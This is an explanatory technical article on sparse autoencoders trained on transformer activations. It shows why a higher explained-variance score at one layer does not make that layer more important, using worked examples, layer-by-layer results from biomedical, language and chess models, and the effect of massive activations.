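# Explained variance in sparse autoencoders and the importance of features at different layers

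## Sparse autoencoders, explained variance and three meanings of importance

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals. Researchers train SAEs at many depths of the same model and can compare their scores. If the SAE at layer 20 explains 95% of the variance and the SAE at layer 8 explains 85%, the layer-20 SAE rebuilds its own layer's activations more closely, but this doesn't show that its features matter more for what the model does.

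Concluding that a layer is more important because its sparse autoencoder explains more variance depends on four claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true: that the percentages for the two layers measure the same thing, that a closer fit preserves more of what the model uses, that a dictionary with a closer fit contains better features, and that better features make their layer more important. The conclusion is tempting because in much of statistics a model that explains more variance has captured more of what is going on, and because one percentage per layer is easy to rank.

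### The transformer layer and the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens' vectors, while the MLP processes each token separately. Both steps take a linear projection of the token's current vector as input and add their result back to that vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

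That running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. If $x_l$ is the stream going into layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what the layer computes, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

Layers communicate only through the residual stream. Whatever layer 21 uses from layers 1 to 20 reaches it through the current token's stream or, via attention, an earlier token's. Zeroing the whole stream after layer 8 would erase everything the model had computed about the text, as would zeroing it after layer 20. By this measure, all depths are equally important. Differences appear only for parts of the stream, such as a single direction or the contribution $F_l$ of one layer.

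An SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 20 therefore describes more than what layer 20 itself does, though the two are easy to confuse. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a feature found at layer 20 may carry information that layer 3 added.

Some recent designs depart from the single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a residual stream several times the usual width, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes layers that take a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, warn that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. SAE papers mostly use the open models GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma, which all have a single stream.

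### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

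Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ tests the input for one pattern, and the ReLU function sets every negative result to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation, sums the results and adds the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to produce the reconstruction. A feature consists of one of these directions and its activation, which changes from token to token.

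The number of features is the dictionary's width, $n$. It usually far exceeds the dimension of $x$, and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million features. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. With enough active features reconstruction becomes trivial, so training has to hold L0 down. The baseline loss does this with a penalty on the total size of the activations:

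$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The TopK variant drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly.

This loss includes neither the language model's output nor the meaning of the features. Training rewards the SAE for matching $x$ and for using few features, regardless of how later layers use $x$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic one can state in words. They call a feature interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Sparsity often produces such features, but the loss does not require them.

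### Explained variance by formula and by hand

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and models. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial baseline that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), here in the form that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use. Explained variance (EV) is its complement:

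$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1. An SAE that does no better than predicting the mean activation has an EV of 0, and one that does worse has a negative EV.

Suppose we have four two-dimensional activations with mean (5, 2), and an SAE with a single feature pointing along the first axis. The SAE's offset supplies the constant 2 in the second coordinate.

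| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (10, 2) | 0 | 25 |
| (2, 3) | (2, 2) | 1 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 40 |

FVU is 2/40, or 0.05, so explained variance is 95%. The SAE has learned nothing about how the second coordinate varies, but this lowers explained variance by only five percentage points because nearly all the variance lies along the first coordinate.

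Now suppose every reconstruction is too large by 1 in the first coordinate. The squared errors become 1, 2, 2 and 1, which total 6, and explained variance falls to 85%. The formula in some papers would still give 95%. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator, where Delisle and Tan use its mean square. A constant error has no variance, so the shift doesn't change the result. The choice of formula alone can therefore produce the ten-point difference between layers 20 and 8.

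Preprocessing also affects explained variance. Gao and colleagues centre each activation vector and scale it to unit length before they compute any error, so a token with an unusually long vector counts no more than the rest. Delisle and Tan measure variance without that scaling, so such tokens can dominate the total. Gao and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare errors between SAEs of different widths, since a wider dictionary achieves a low error more easily. Percentages from two layers are comparable only if the formula, preprocessing, width, L0 and sample of text are all the same.

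Explained variance does not directly measure how much information an SAE preserves. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 for an SAE on image activations and takes this to show that the sparse code preserves most of the original information. In the table above, however, an SAE with 95% explained variance preserves no information about one of the two coordinates. Whether that loss is serious depends on what the coordinate is used for.

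### Three meanings of importance

Calling a feature important may mean that removing it changes the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan define a feature's importance as the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when they set that feature to zero in the reconstruction, compared with the loss on the intact reconstruction. In GPT-2, removing one feature can raise perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 17%. The analogous test for a layer is to delete its contribution $F_l$ and see how the model's behaviour changes.

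Importance can also mean how useful a feature is to a person, or to a simple classifier called a probe, for identifying what information the activations hold. Gao and colleagues test this with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fit a one-variable classifier to every feature in turn and keep the best result. A feature can score well on this test even if the model doesn't use the information.

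In the third sense, a feature is important if changing it steers the model as intended, for example if turning up a "hair" feature produces fluent text about hair. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search dictionaries for features matching a given concept, separately scores how prominently a feature activates on the concept, how selective it is and how well it steers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three, so a feature with full marks for activation and selectivity but none for steering would still score 67 out of 100.

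Such features exist. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix gives a value for each vocabulary item, and both scores use the 20 items with the highest values. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measured how much the best-ranked of the 20 items gained in rank and probability.

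Feature 9508 at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is about 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it moderately, the model wrote about a teacher. When they amplified it more, the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. When they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features scored high on both measures. The input score is a narrow test of readability, because a zero means that the tokens that activate the feature differ from the tokens it promotes. A person might still work out from the context what activates it.

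Neither score measures the damage from removing a feature, and neither reliably predicts it. Zeroing a feature changes nothing on tokens where it was inactive, so removing one that fires once in a million tokens barely changes the average loss. The same feature may still steer well, because Arad and colleagues add a fixed amount to its activation whether or not it was active.

A feature that causes heavy damage is not necessarily worth interpreting. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly on the same models from different random starting points and looked for each feature's counterpart in the other runs. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. Each training run divides these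 values among its features differently, so one of the damaging features may be an accident of a single run.

### Where the inference breaks

Explained variance describes how well a whole dictionary fits one layer on one sample of text. Importance, in the senses of removal and steering, concerns how a feature or layer affects the model's output. The 95% for layer 20 applies to the dictionary as a whole, including both the feature whose removal does the most damage and the one that never fires, so it cannot be used to rank features. Explained variance is also weak evidence of how readable the features are. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could assign a separate direction to every possible activation. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but its features would have no structure worth studying.

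The worked example shows that an SAE with higher explained variance can preserve less of the information that later layers use. Suppose those layers use only the second coordinate. The SAE with 95% explained variance then loses all the information they use. Another SAE that reconstructed the second coordinate exactly, but made squared errors totalling 6 on the first, would explain 85% of the variance and lose none of that information.

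Real models have some of this structure. *Talking Heads*, a study of how transformer layers communicate, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds. A subspace that small can hold a tiny share of the variance, in which case an SAE could miss it entirely with little effect on its explained variance.

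## How explained variance changes from the first layer to the last

Published measurements do not show explained variance rising with depth, so they don't support giving deeper layers more weight on the grounds that their SAEs score higher. In a transformer for hospital records, explained variance is highest at the input. In a model of gene activity, it peaks about a fifth of the way through the network and is lowest at the last layer. In the language model Qwen3-8B, it is lowest in the second half of the network.

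### Layer-by-layer scores in three biomedical models

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer (14.5 million parameters) that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each event, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin, is one token. They trained a separate SAE at each of ten points in the residual stream, from the input (layer 0) to after the final normalisation (layer 9). All the SAEs had the same width, L0 and number of training steps, so differences between layers cannot come from these settings. They did this on two datasets, INSPECT (19,000 outpatients) and MIMIC-IV (425,000 intensive-care admissions).

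*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did the same for two models of gene activity in single cells. Geneformer takes a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT takes the activity values themselves. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each layer, using the same settings for all layers of a given model.

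Explained variance, in percent, with the size of each dictionary and its L0:

| | FlatASCEND, INSPECT | FlatASCEND, MIMIC-IV | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,072 | 3,072 | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| L0 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Layer 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 92.0 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 93.0 |
| Layer 2 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 84.8 | 93.2 |
| Layer 3 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
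| Layer 4 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| Layer 5 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 84.6 | 92.1 |
| Layer 6 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| Layer 7 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 85.7 |
| Layer 8 | 85.7 | 88.6 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| Layer 9 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 86.9 |
| Layer 10 | | | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| Layer 11 | | | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Layer 12 | | | 81.0 | |
| Layer 13 | | | 80.1 | |
| Layer 14 | | | 80.0 | |
| Layer 15 | | | 78.8 | |
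| Layer 16 | | | 76.9 | |
| Layer 17 | | | 76.8 | |

All four curves end lower than they began, but their shapes differ. Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve on both datasets, with its lowest point at layer 6. This fits INSPECT, where explained variance rises by 1.2 points after layer 6, but on MIMIC-IV it keeps falling through the last layer. For scGPT, explained variance stays level above 92% for six layers, drops sharply at layer 7 and then regains about three points.

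The tokens in these models are clinical events or genes rather than text, and FlatASCEND is tiny by current standards. The models are still useful here because explained variance is available for every layer under the same settings, along with other measurements of what the features are good for.

### Whether the best-scoring layers were the most useful

Kendiukhov measured how many features at each layer match known biology. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activate it most strongly and tested whether they belong together in any of five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. By this measure, a feature is important if it carries information that a person can recognise. The measure undercounts features for biology that the databases lack.

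He also ran a harder test on gene regulation, using cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of a single gene. For 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off), he checked whether the features that responded to this change were linked to the factor's known targets. He ran the test at four layers, with SAEs trained on cells from several tissues.

| Geneformer layer | Explained variance | Features matching known biology | Transcription factors with a matching response |
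|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 58.6% | 0 of 48 |
| 4 | 85.3% | 53.9% | not tested |
| 5 | 84.6% | 52.1% | 4 of 48 |
| 8 | 80.4% | 45.4% | not tested |
| 11 | 81.6% | 56.2% | 5 of 48 |
| 16 | 76.9% | 54.7% | not tested |
| 17 | 76.8% | 47.0% | 1 of 48 |

Layer 4 has the best reconstruction but does not lead on either measure. Layer 0 has the most recognisable features but no success on regulation. Layer 16's explained variance is more than eight points lower than layer 4's, yet a slightly larger share of its features match known biology. Across all 18 layers, the correlation between explained variance and the share of matching features is about 0.5 in Kendiukhov's figures. It is about −0.3 across scGPT's 12 layers, so the direction of the relationship depends on the model.

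The regulatory counts are too small to rank layers 5 and 11, which differ by one transcription factor. The counts also come from different SAEs than the explained variance figures, which describe SAEs trained on a single cell line. At layer 11, the single-cell-line SAE matched 3 of the 48 factors. The multi-tissue SAE gained five and lost three, which Kendiukhov takes as a sign of chance variation. The counts do show that a layer can have recognisable features and an above-average score while its features reveal nothing about regulation.

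Kendiukhov tested the effect of removing features at only one layer of Geneformer, layer 11. Zeroing each of 50 well-annotated features disturbed the model's output for the matching genes more than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. The same test at layer 7 of scGPT, that model's worst-reconstructed layer, found no such difference. Comparing the two results gives only weak evidence about the effect of depth, because he had to give scGPT placeholder activity values instead of real ones.

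The natural test for FlatASCEND is whether features from the well-reconstructed layers predict a patient's outcome better than features from the other layers. Sainsbury and colleagues tabulate prediction results only for layer 6, the worst-reconstructed layer on INSPECT. They averaged each feature over a patient's record, trained a simple classifier to predict death, and scored it by AUC, the probability that a patient who died receives a higher risk score than one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

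When predicting death from full patient records in INSPECT, layer-6 features reached an AUC of 0.929, against 0.811 for the raw activations. But full records include events close to death, such as the withdrawal of treatment, that reveal the outcome. When Sainsbury and colleagues used only the first year of each record to predict death within three years, the AUC was 0.697 for the features and 0.800 for the raw activations. That window contained only 41 deaths.

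The simplest baseline, which counts how often each type of event occurs in a record, gives a rough idea of how layer-0 features would have performed. Those features respond mostly to one or a few event types, and the SAE at layer 0 reconstructs its input almost perfectly, so averaging the features over a record should give something close to the event counts. The counts scored higher than the layer-6 features in the one-year test on INSPECT (0.785 against 0.697) and in a 48-hour test on MIMIC-IV (0.864 against 0.836), but lower in the 48-hour test on a third dataset, eICU (0.827 against 0.871). If the counts are a fair substitute for layer-0 features, a layer that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly can be more or less useful than layer 6, depending on the patients.

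Changing the SAE at a fixed layer gives a cleaner comparison. At layer 6 on INSPECT, raising L0 from 8 to 32 lifted explained variance from 67.1% to 93.9%, while the AUC on full records rose only from 0.916 to 0.938. Raising L0 further, to 128, increased the AUC to 0.960 but worsened predictions of length of hospital stay. The features explained 13% of the variation in length of stay at an L0 of 16, but at 128 they did worse than always guessing the average. A regression on the raw activations explained 67%.

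The share of features that reappear when an SAE is retrained tracks depth more closely than it tracks explained variance. Sainsbury and colleagues trained the INSPECT SAEs from three random starting points and counted the features that reappeared each time. The share fell from 42.3% at layer 0 to 24.1% at layer 3, 21.0% at layer 6 and 19.8% at layer 9. Between layers 6 and 9, explained variance rose slightly while reproducibility fell. At these two layers, they also suppressed features for high INR (a measure of slow blood clotting) to test whether the model's predicted effect of warfarin would shrink. At both layers, the change was within the range produced by suppressing random features.

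### Language models and a chess network

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) gives the broadest comparison across language models, covering public residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Explained variance stayed above 0.7 at every layer measured and above 0.8 at most of them. It was lowest for the Llama SAEs and in the second half of Qwen3-8B's layers. Three groups trained these SAEs with different methods, so a gap between two models may reflect the SAEs more than the models.

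These percentages also overstate how much variance the SAE explains, because Cagnetta and Acevedo divide the squared error by the total squared length of the activations without first subtracting the mean. In the four-point example from the previous section, the total squared length is 156, but the squared distances from the mean add up to only 40. The same SAE, with a squared error of 2, therefore scores 98.7% instead of 95%, and an SAE that always output the mean would score 74% instead of zero. Real activations may have a much smaller mean than this example, but a score above 70% on this measure is not by itself evidence of a good reconstruction. If the mean makes up a growing share of the activations with depth, the score can rise even though the SAE captures no more of the variation between tokens.

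The same study found that features tend to stay active for longer in deeper layers, which explained variance does not measure. Cagnetta and Acevedo took the 1,000 most active features at each layer and counted how many consecutive tokens each stayed active. In Gemma 2 2B, the average grew from 1.1 tokens at layer 0 to 1.8 deeper in the network. The average grew in all five models, mostly in the first half of the network, then leveled off or declined slightly. Deeper features therefore seem to follow things that span more text, such as a topic, even where reconstruction is no better.

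The SAEs released with *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) allow better-controlled comparisons between layers. They cover every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with target L0s of 10 and 100, so a researcher can plot explained variance against depth in one model while holding the site, dictionary size and target L0 fixed. McDougall and colleagues plot how reconstruction improves with L0 for SAEs in the middle of each model, and report that FVU is roughly the same at all three sites.

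*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero in which each square of the board is a token. The researchers trained sparse replacements for the MLPs and attention steps rather than SAEs on the residual stream. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, and each attention step with a sparse attention module built for the same purpose. Both kinds of replacement had 16,384 features per layer, with 30 active on each square. Explained variance exceeded 0.6 in every layer for both kinds, but for the attention modules it dipped in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues link the dip to more complex movement of information between squares in those layers.

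Lin and colleagues' case study suggests that the poorly reconstructed middle layers are still important. In one position, an available checkmate depends on a bishop guarding a square next to the king. They traced the information about the bishop's reach to three attention features, at layers 1, 7 and 8. This is a single position, but ranking layers by explained variance would have given less weight to the two middle-layer features.

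### Why early layers may be easier to reconstruct

Early activations still depend mostly on the current token, which may explain the high scores near the input. The INSPECT data contain only 220 event types and the dictionary has 3,072 features, so an SAE at the input could give each event type its own feature. Later layers mix in information from the rest of the record, so the same event produces different vectors in different patients. The SAE must then build each vector from a combination of features, and the fixed limit of 16 features per vector leaves more error.

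This is a hypothesis, but the features are consistent with it. In FlatASCEND, 45.7% of layer-0 features respond to a single event type, compared with 0.5% at layer 6. The average number of event types per feature rises from 2.9 to 29.9. At the first layer of the language models that Cagnetta and Acevedo studied, almost every feature activates on one token at a time, as a detector for particular words would. In the chess network, one transcoder feature at layer 0 activates only on the opponent's knights.

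The number of active features seems to limit explained variance more than the size of the dictionary does. At layer 6 of FlatASCEND, quadrupling the dictionary from 1,536 to 6,144 features raised explained variance only from 84.2% to 85.1%. Doubling the number of active features (L0) from 16 to 32 raised it from 84.8% to 93.9%, which is higher than layer 2's explained variance at an L0 of 16. A direct test of the hypothesis would measure how many active features each layer needs to reach the same explained variance.

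Geneformer fits this pattern less well because its explained variance rises slightly between layers 0 and 4 before it falls. Its layer 0 comes after the first transformer layer, so the activations there already contain information from other genes in the cell. That could explain why explained variance starts well below 100%, but not why it then rises. Dead features, which never activate, don't explain the later decline, because no layer has more than 70 of them out of 4,608 features.

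### When scores from two layers are comparable

L0 can change a score more than depth does. Among the INSPECT SAEs with an L0 of 16, the best and worst layers differ by about 15 points, while changing L0 from 8 to 32 at layer 6 moves the score by 27 points. The same L0 can also give different scores in different models. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024) trained SAEs with an L0 of 128 on three Pythia language models, sharing each SAE among several neighbouring layers. Average explained variance was 89.2% for the smallest model, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and 81.8% for the largest, which has 2,048. This may be partly because the same number of active features has to describe a much larger vector in the largest model, though the models differ in more than width.

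In Ghilardi and colleagues' results, SAEs shared between neighbouring layers scored only about 1.5 points lower than SAEs trained for every layer. If one dictionary can serve several adjacent layers almost as well as their own dictionaries do, a difference of a point or two between those layers is weak evidence that one of them holds something more valuable.

A handful of tokens can also determine the score. Cagnetta and Acevedo excluded tokens whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median, mostly tokens with massive activations. This removed less than 1% of tokens in every model and changed most scores by less than 0.03. In Qwen3-8B, however, these few tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15, so its middle layers can look poorly or well reconstructed depending on the exclusion rule. In other SAEs, massive activations inflate the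 score because the SAE captures the one direction that dominates the variance. McDougall and colleagues use a different rule, excluding the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a text.

Layer numbering also differs between models. In FlatASCEND layer 0 is the input, while in Geneformer and Gemma Scope 2 it follows the first transformer layer, so comparing "layer 0" across them compares a model's raw input with the output of a full round of attention and MLP processing. A score at the last layer can be equally misleading if it is measured after the final normalisation, which rescales each vector and so removes much of the difference in length between tokens. This matters little in FlatASCEND, where the score on INSPECT rises by only 0.3 points between layers 8 and 9. Ghilardi and colleagues left the last layer of each Pythia model out of their groups because its reconstruction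 errors followed a distinct pattern.

The residual stream also tends to grow with depth, because every layer adds to it. In the notation of the previous section,

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_{l+1}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x_l\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|F_l(x_l)\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[x_l \cdot F_l(x_l)].$$

The average squared length of activations in the residual stream increases from one layer to the next unless a layer's additions point strongly against what is already there. McDougall and colleagues report that raw activation norms can differ between layers and sites by several orders of magnitude. Dividing the reconstruction error by the variance removes these differences in scale from the explained variance score, but not from training.

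If one layer's activations are $c$ times larger than another's, the squared error in the baseline SAE loss grows by a factor of $c^2$, but the penalty on feature activations grows only by a factor of $c$. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty is therefore weaker relative to the error on the layer with larger activations, so the SAE uses more features and explains more variance. McDougall and colleagues avoid this by dividing the activations at each site by a fixed number, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1, and converting the SAE back to the original scale after training. Ghilardi and colleagues train directly on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) because activation sizes differ between layers.

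As later layers add variance to the residual stream, an early layer's signal becomes a smaller share of the total, and rescaling all the activations at a layer doesn't change that share. Suppose an early layer writes a signal with a variance of 1 into a stream whose total variance is 10. An SAE that misses the signal there loses ten percentage points of explained variance. If the signal survives unchanged until the total variance reaches 100, missing it lowers explained variance by only one point, even if later layers still depend on it.

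## How one dominant direction can raise the score

In the middle layers of several widely studied language models, more than 90% of the variance lies along a single direction, because a few activation values are extreme on a few tokens. An SAE that reconstructs only this direction scores above 90% in these layers, so a high explained variance is weak evidence that the SAE has captured the rest of the activations.

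### Massive activations and attention sinks

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive activations. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations in this model always appear in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they appear only on the first token, and in Mistral-7B they also appear on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

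Massive activations barely vary from text to text, so they carry almost no information about the particular text, yet the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Performance barely changed when they set the same values to their averages instead, or when they zeroed four values of median size.

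Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that carry little meaning but receive a large share of the attention from other tokens. Before each attention step, the model normalises every token's vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that this turns the vectors of tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors with few large entries. Attention then compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. According to *House of Cards* (2024), queries tend to point in a similar direction to the keys of tokens with massive activations and away from the other keys, so these tokens receive most of the attention. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, interpret this as a way for an attention head to do nothing. The sink token passes on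 a vector close to zero, so a head that focuses on it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the middle layers trigger no new ones. *House of Cards* reports that they shrink near the last layer. An SAE at any layer between where they appear and where they shrink therefore has to reconstruct them.

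### How a few tokens come to hold most of the variance

Variance depends on squared distances, so a rare but very distant group of tokens can account for most of it. Suppose 1 token in 100 has the same huge vector, 50 units from the average of the others, and the others scatter around their average with a mean squared distance of 1. The variance along the line between the two groups is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 24.8, and all the remaining variation adds about 1. The first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which the activations vary most, then accounts for about 96% of the variance. GPT-2 is close to this example. Delisle and Tan found activations of extreme length on 1.4% of its tokens, and PC1 accounted for 96.9% of the variance at its middle layer.

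Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for a single text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $c = M/R$. The share of the total squared length that lies along the leading direction is then at least

$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. Even if they don't line up at all, a first token 100 times as long as each of 999 others gives $c \approx 10$ and a share of at least 91%.

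The first token's unusually long vector explains a pattern that researchers call a compression valley, in which the activations of a text seem to collapse onto a few directions in the middle layers. To test this explanation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first MLP of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, the attention sink disappeared and most of the collapse did not happen. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, more than one layer contributes, so deleting a single contribution only partly removed the valley. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors instead of enlarging the first.

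The proof concerns total squared length, whereas explained variance is computed after subtracting the mean activation. Delisle and Tan did subtract the mean, and PC1 still held between 69% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied.

### Splitting the score into two parts

The reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ has a part along PC1, $e_1$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_c$. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $e$. The variance of the activations splits the same way, into $V_1$ along PC1 and $V_c$ in all other directions, which Delisle and Tan call content variance. If $w_1 = V_1/(V_1+V_c)$ is PC1's share, then

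$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_c\|^2}{V_1 + V_c} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The second step divides each error by the corresponding variance and multiplies the result by that variance's share of the total. This makes the unexplained fraction a weighted average in which content has a weight of only $1-w_1$.

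SAEs usually rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because squared-error training rewards them most for getting the largest direction right. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

If PC1 holds 90% of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is ten times the unexplained share of the total. If PC1 holds 99%, it is a hundred times as large.

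Two invented layers show what this does to a comparison. Both SAEs rebuild PC1 perfectly.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance | 94% | 11% |
| Content variance left unexplained | 20% | 15% |
| Total variance left unexplained | 0.06 × 20% = 1.2% | 0.89 × 15% ≈ 13.3% |
| Explained variance | 98.8% | about 86.7% |

Layer A scores 12 points higher, but its SAE reconstructs the content less well. If that SAE reconstructed only PC1 and none of the content, it would still score 94%, higher than layer B. To match layer A's 98.8%, the SAE at layer B would have to explain more than 98.6% of the content variance.

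### The gap in nine language models

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on ten models, usually at the middle layer, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. They report both scores for nine of the models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Content variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
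| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest explained variance and the worst content reconstruction, with 33.0% of its content variance unexplained. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest explained variance but ranks fifth of nine on content. The SAEs learned something beyond PC1. GPT-2's SAE left 14% of the content variance unexplained. A reconstruction from the 64 largest of the remaining principal components on each token, which uses the same number of coefficients, left 36% unexplained.

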